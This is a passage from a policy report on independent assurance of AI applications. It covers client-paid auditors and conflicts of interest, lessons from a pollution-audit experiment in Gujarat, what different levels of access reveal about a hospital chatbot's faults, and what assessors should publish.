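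| White House accord | Nobody specified; each company picks its own | The company that hires the auditor | A committee of the company's board | The company is to fix the problem; no outside penalty | Signed but not enacted; auditors due by 31 December 2026 |
| Paris Call | Nobody specified | Not specified | The public, for findings that are not sensitive | Not specified | Signed but not enacted |

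## Can an assurer be independent of its client and still get enough access?

An assurer that offends its client may lose the next contract and the access it needs to do the work. Keeping its distance avoids this pressure, but the assurer may then see no more than any member of the public. *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (Bogen, 2025) sorts hundreds of assessment methods by scope and independence, and concludes that each one trades access for credibility. An experiment with pollution auditors in India suggests that better rules can remove much of the pressure to please the client. For an application like the hospital chatbot, the most important kind of access is also not the hardest to get.

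### What a paying client can influence

Payment creates a conflict of interest mainly when the payer gains from a good result. A hospital deciding whether to buy a chatbot wants to hear about its faults, while the contractor selling it wants it to pass. The health care organisation that paid Resaro to test another company's chest X-ray system was in the same position as the hospital. The difference shrinks after launch, because the hospital managers who chose the chatbot would also prefer not to withdraw it.

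Credit ratings provide some evidence for this distinction. One study compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

A client can influence what an assessment covers without asking anyone to report anything false. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a critique of New York's law on frontier AI developers, lists four jobs for an assessor: checking that a developer follows its own safety framework, repeating its capability tests, attacking its safeguards, and judging whether the framework is good enough. A developer that pays for only the first could pass with a weak framework. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a badly designed assessment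 system could overlook the most important risks, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is New York City's hiring law, whose scope seems to have been too narrow to change much.

An assurer can also be lenient in its findings. Suppose 20 of the chatbot's 500 replies are clearly wrong and another 15 are borderline, perhaps because they omit a useful warning. An assurer that accepts the borderline replies reports 96% accuracy, and one that rejects them reports 93%. If the pass mark is 95%, the contractor passes with the first assurer and fails with the second, though either could defend its decision.

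A client that controls the assurer's report can withhold it if the system fails. Brundage and colleagues note that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information. Most scores from Singapore's trials also stayed confidential.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best experimental evidence on auditors paid by their clients comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year and sends pollution readings to the state regulator. The rules looked strict, since auditors needed scientific qualifications, had to renew their certification every two years, and could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row.

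*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors filed false reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, they changed four things:

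- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year.
- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid 52,500 rupees per audit to the more accurate half of the auditors, 40,000 to the next quarter and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

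Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80%.

Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and the share of readings they reported as within the limit was 18 percentage points lower under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come merely from attracting more honest firms. This is also relevant to Britain's plan to start with professional skills and a code of ethics, because Gujarat's auditors already had the qualifications, and the same firms reported more truthfully when their incentives changed.

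The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in water, and the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that drop. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

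The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was only slightly above. Plants seem to have cleaned up when an honest report was likely to lead to a penalty.

The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise that comparison. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. Repeat measurements do little if a plant can still replace a strict auditor with a lenient one, and auditors could take a higher fee without reporting more accurately if nobody checked their work. The package cost about $1,300 per plant, and the researchers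 tentatively estimated its benefits at $7,300. The experiment ran for only two years, so the colleges had little time to start colluding with the auditors.

### What carries over to AI

A measurement can be repeated only if two people can take it in the same way. A second laboratory can test the same outlet for the same pollutant, but an AI application often has no single correct reading. Two honest clinicians might disagree about whether a reply to a worried patient was safe. If the assurer's bonus depended on matching the second clinician's judgement, the assurer would have an incentive to guess her preferences.

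The method works better for factual replies. Suppose an assurer tests the chatbot on 500 questions and marks 20 wrong answers as correct. An outside expert rescores 100 randomly chosen stored replies without seeing the original verdicts. She has about a 99% chance of drawing at least one of the 20. At two minutes a reply, the check takes a little over three hours. The check would not reveal that the assurer had chosen easy questions, so someone would also have to review the question list or write a new one.

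An overseer of AI assurers could also look for results bunched just inside the passing range, a cheaper check that needs no second test. In Gujarat, under the old system, 73% of the particle readings that auditors reported were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. If most of one AI assurance firm's clients score 95% or 96% where the pass mark is 95%, its work deserves a closer look. Bunching can also be innocent, because developers may keep fixing an application until it passes and then stop. The researchers ruled out the equivalent explanation in Gujarat only because they had the repeat readings.

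Randomly assigning AI assurers to clients would be harder than assigning auditors to the plants that Duflo and colleagues studied. About nine in ten of those plants made textiles, so one competent auditor could replace another. AI assurers are less interchangeable because they have to know the sector. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an assurer for more than a year if it needs a long time to learn about the client.

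The largest difference is that Gujarat had legal limits and a regulator that sometimes closed plants, whereas most AI assurance is voluntary and the hospital sets its own pass mark. A more truthful report on the chatbot would change little if nobody had to act on it. There is also no evidence that AI assurers invent results on anything like the scale of Gujarat's auditors, though nobody has checked by repeating a random sample of their tests. If they invent fewer results, the same reforms might achieve less.

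### Reducing the client's hold

Several remedies change who chooses the assessor or who pays for the work. The clearinghouse proposed for the United States would change both. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a fund that AI companies would pay into jointly. No assessor would then depend on a single company for payment, but the body running the fund would need protection from the companies that finance it.

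Other remedies leave the client paying but restrict the terms. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge upfront, so that a client could not withhold the fee after seeing a poor rating. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, proposes terms for outside evaluators who work inside frontier AI companies. The companies would not own or govern the evaluators, the evaluators would do no other significant business with the companies, and no payment would depend on the findings. The evaluators would keep full editorial control. Companies would also bring in several organisations and let them make their disagreements public.

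These conditions would suit the hospital's assurer too. The ban on other business matters most for large consultancies, which might test a chatbot for a low fee in the hope of winning a bigger contract later. But the ban also excludes firms that know the client's systems well, and in a small market the hospital might struggle to find anyone else.

Rules on payment do not remove every reward a client can offer. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the employment check in AEF-1, the Forum's longer standard for independence, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also argues that the standard cannot deal with the hope of future access. In his invented example, an evaluator is assessing his sister's company when she offers him a job at four times his salary, and he also worries that he won't be invited to do the next evaluation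 if his report is critical.

Cooling-off periods are a fairly simple remedy for the conflict of interest that job offers create. Brundage and colleagues recommend them for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction. They make recruitment harder in a field that is already short of skilled people, but barring auditors for a year or so from joining a company they have just assessed seems justified.

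Future access is a harder problem because it affects even an unpaid evaluator. An assurer with many clients can survive losing one. In the discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a commenter from the AI safety group Redwood says the group could also survive losing its official relationships with developers, because it does not depend on them much. A specialist whose whole business is testing two developers' models is in a weaker position. It needs a right of access that the client cannot withdraw, either in law or in a contract that covers several assessments.

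### What each level of access reveals

How much access an assurer needs depends on the fault it is trying to find. Suppose the hospital shortened its fasting rule from twelve hours to six in March, but the old leaflet stayed in the chatbot's collection beside the new one. For one in ten questions about fasting, the chatbot finds the old leaflet and gives the old rule.

| What the assurer can use | What it can learn about this fault | What it still cannot tell |
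|---|---|---|
| Replies only | The chatbot sometimes says twelve hours | Whether the model invented the figure or found it in a document |
| Logs with the passages behind each reply | The wrong replies came from the old leaflet, and how many patients received one | Whether other old leaflets are waiting for someone to ask about them |
| The document collection and written procedures | Which other leaflets are out of date, and whether anyone has the job of removing them | Whether staff follow the procedure |
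| Staff | The nurse who used to remove old leaflets left in January | Whether removing this leaflet would stop the wrong replies |
| A working copy of the application | The wrong replies stop when the tester deletes the leaflet | Very little about this fault |
| The model's inner workings | Possibly why it still says twelve hours, if deleting the leaflet does not help | How the hospital manages its leaflets |

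An assurer that sees only the replies could easily underestimate the problem. If 25 of its 500 questions concern fasting, it can expect to see two or three wrong replies, but it has about a 7% chance of seeing none. It also needs a correct answer key. If the hospital wrote the key from the old leaflet, the assurer would mark the wrong replies as right and the right ones as wrong.

Logs show how many people the fault has affected. At 1,000 questions a week, if the share about fasting stays the same, about five patients a week get the old rule. That makes about 150 patients after 30 weeks, and the hospital can find out whether any of them came to harm. Checking the collection of leaflets can reveal faults that no patient has met yet, and a clerk could compare it with the hospital's current list in an afternoon. Conversations with staff help to explain why the fault arose and whether it will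 recur, which is why Kim and colleagues ask people in each role what they were responsible for.

Information about the model's inner workings is the least useful here. Casper and colleagues, cited in CDT's (2025) comments on a Californian draft report, argue that rigorous evaluation requires information about both training and deployment. For the leaflet, nearly all the information that matters is about deployment, and the hospital and its contractor hold it. Information about training would matter more for a hiring tool that had learned a bias from past decisions, or for a developer's claim that its model has no dangerous abilities.

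Unlike the others, an assurer that uses only the public website need not announce itself. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so plants could run their filters on the day. A contractor that knows the week of a test could likewise switch the chatbot to a better model until the test ends. The hospital could let the assurer pose as a patient first, then hand over the logs of those conversations. A website's terms of use may forbid testing without such permission. Brundage and colleagues therefore want legal protection for good-faith testing of frontier AI, provided the testers follow established good practice.

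More access does not automatically produce better evidence. An assurer with 10,000 conversations and two days to review them, for example, still has to choose which ones to read. Several AI companies have now promised to let outside evaluators see their operations, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results useful.

### Why deployers withhold access, and what can help

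The contractor may want to keep trade secrets from rivals, such as how it wrote its instructions to the model or built its search. The usual solution is a confidentiality agreement. For more sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing it to only part of the audit team, on the client's premises, or having an AI system summarise what the auditors may not read directly. If only part of the team sees the material, fewer people can notice a mistake. An AI summariser could omit important details, so the auditors would need some way to test it. interface, a European technology policy group, favours a protected setting for outside assessors of general-purpose models, but small assurers may be unable to afford the running costs.

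The chatbot's logs contain patients' names, illnesses and appointments. If the hospital blanks out every name before sharing the logs, the assurer cannot see faults such as the chatbot opening Mrs Shah's appointment when Mr Jones asked. The hospital can preserve that evidence by replacing each name with the same code wherever it appears. For rare conditions, the remaining details may still identify someone. It is then safer for the assurer to read the logs inside the hospital's own system, although this takes longer and needs staff to supervise.

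Giving an assurer access creates security risks, because an attacker could use the assurer's password or a list of the chatbot's weaknesses. A temporary account and a disconnected copy of the chatbot, like the one for testing agents, reduce both risks, but someone has to keep the copy close enough to the live version for the results to apply. DSIT also wanted to turn its planned list of information requirements into guidelines, which should ease clients' fear of sharing more than they need to.

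The hospital cannot give an assurer a model that it only rents, but it can require its contractor to provide logs, tests and notice of model updates, and can ask the technology company for any outside assessment of the model. A small hospital has little power to negotiate with a company that has thousands of customers, so hospitals would do better to buy jointly or copy one another's contract terms. The technology company also chooses what its assessment covers. Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents leading developers, describes outside assessments as a complement to internal ones "where appropriate", which leaves the developer to decide when they are appropriate.

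A law could take some of the decision about access away from the developer. A bill in the New York State Legislature would require large frontier developers to give an outside verifier unredacted copies of the documents they publish and any other materials that are "reasonably necessary". The bill does not cover a hospital's contractor. The phrase "reasonably necessary" also leaves much open to dispute, and an assurer that had to go to court for a document might not finish its work until the model it was testing had been replaced.

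Better procedures cannot overcome every refusal to give an assurer access. DSIT found that some firms put commercial delivery first or do not realise that their systems pose risks. An assurer can do little about this except report what it asked for and did not get. This is still worth doing, because a buyer who reads that the contractor refused to share its complaints log may conclude that the log contains something damaging.

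### What to keep confidential and what to publish

An assurer can protect a client's secrets without hiding the result. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) recommends disclosing the methods, the assumptions and the version of the system that the assessor examined. Disclosing these doesn't normally require printing the contractor's instructions or a patient's words. A reader also needs to know who chose the scope, who paid, and what access the client refused. The AI Evaluator Forum asks for much of this when it calls for openness about the nature of the access and the terms of the evaluation.

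*AI Gatekeepers* (2026) proposes publishing at two levels. Assessors would disclose their testing methods and standards in aggregate, and publish a short certificate or score for each system. This would let buyers compare products without reading every report, while protecting the details of each client's system. But the hospital could not learn from a score alone that the chatbot's mistakes were all about fasting, so a buyer should be able to see the full report under a confidentiality agreement.

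The client should see a draft, since an assurer can misunderstand how a system works. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without undue influence over the conclusions. One way to separate correction from undue influence is to require the client's comments in writing and publish any that change a finding. Some findings should also be disclosed to others, regardless of the contract. If the assurer finds that the chatbot is giving dangerous advice and the contractor will not act, a confidentiality agreement should not prevent the assurer from telling the hospital or a regulator.

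None of this reveals the assessments that clients never publish. The accounting firm PwC, in comments quoted in NTIA's *Facilitate internal and independent evaluations*, recommended that companies either disclose outside assurance or say that nobody had done any. PwC sells assurance and would benefit from this rule, but the rule would let outsiders learn more from a company's silence. A stronger version would have assurers register each assessment and its planned scope before starting, as medical researchers do with trials. Outsiders could then see, for example, that a contractor had commissioned three assessments and published one. Contractors might respond by commissioning fewer, so registration would work best where buyers already insist on an assessment.

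### When client payment can work

The main argument that client payment can work comes from financial audit, where listed companies pay their auditors and investors still rely on the accounts. An auditor that approves false accounts may face lawsuits, lose clients and fail inspections. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. Client payment also lets the auditor stay long enough to understand the business, and it needs no central body to assign the work.

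The same history includes large failures. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's biggest accounting firms, approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while also earning large consulting fees from it, and collapsed in 2002 after the fraud came out. A bad audit can destroy an audit firm, but that risk did not prevent this one. Congress then created the board that inspects audit firms and limited the other services these firms could sell to the companies they audit. It still let companies pay their own auditors and did not require them to change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the US securities regulator had supported such a requirement.

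Credit rating is even less reassuring. Research on one agency found that its internal surveillance team rated complex debt products more accurately than the team that dealt with the business, and that the gap between the two teams' ratings predicted later downgrades. So the agency knew enough to give better ratings than the ones its clients paid for. Duflo and colleagues conclude from recent American history that firms do not stay reliable without oversight, even when they are few, large and have reputations to lose.

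AI assurers currently face less pressure from liability, reputation and oversight than financial auditors do. A patient harmed by the chatbot has no contract with the assurer and may not know it exists. Reputation works slowly when scores are confidential and nobody compares them with later incidents. Oversight of testing firms is new and mostly voluntary. Automatic liability for every missed failure would probably lead assurers to refuse the riskiest applications, which most need testing, because one unforeseen fault could bankrupt an assurer. *AI Gatekeepers* also treats strict liability of the kind proposed for financial markets as inadequate here, and favours accreditation and independence rules modelled on those for the EU's notified bodies.

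Having the client pay the assurer is therefore easiest to defend when the client is a buyer that has not yet committed to the purchase. The hospital should choose and pay the assurer before it signs with the contractor, fix the fee in advance, and make access to the logs a condition of the purchase. Once it has signed, it has less bargaining power and a greater stake in a favourable result.
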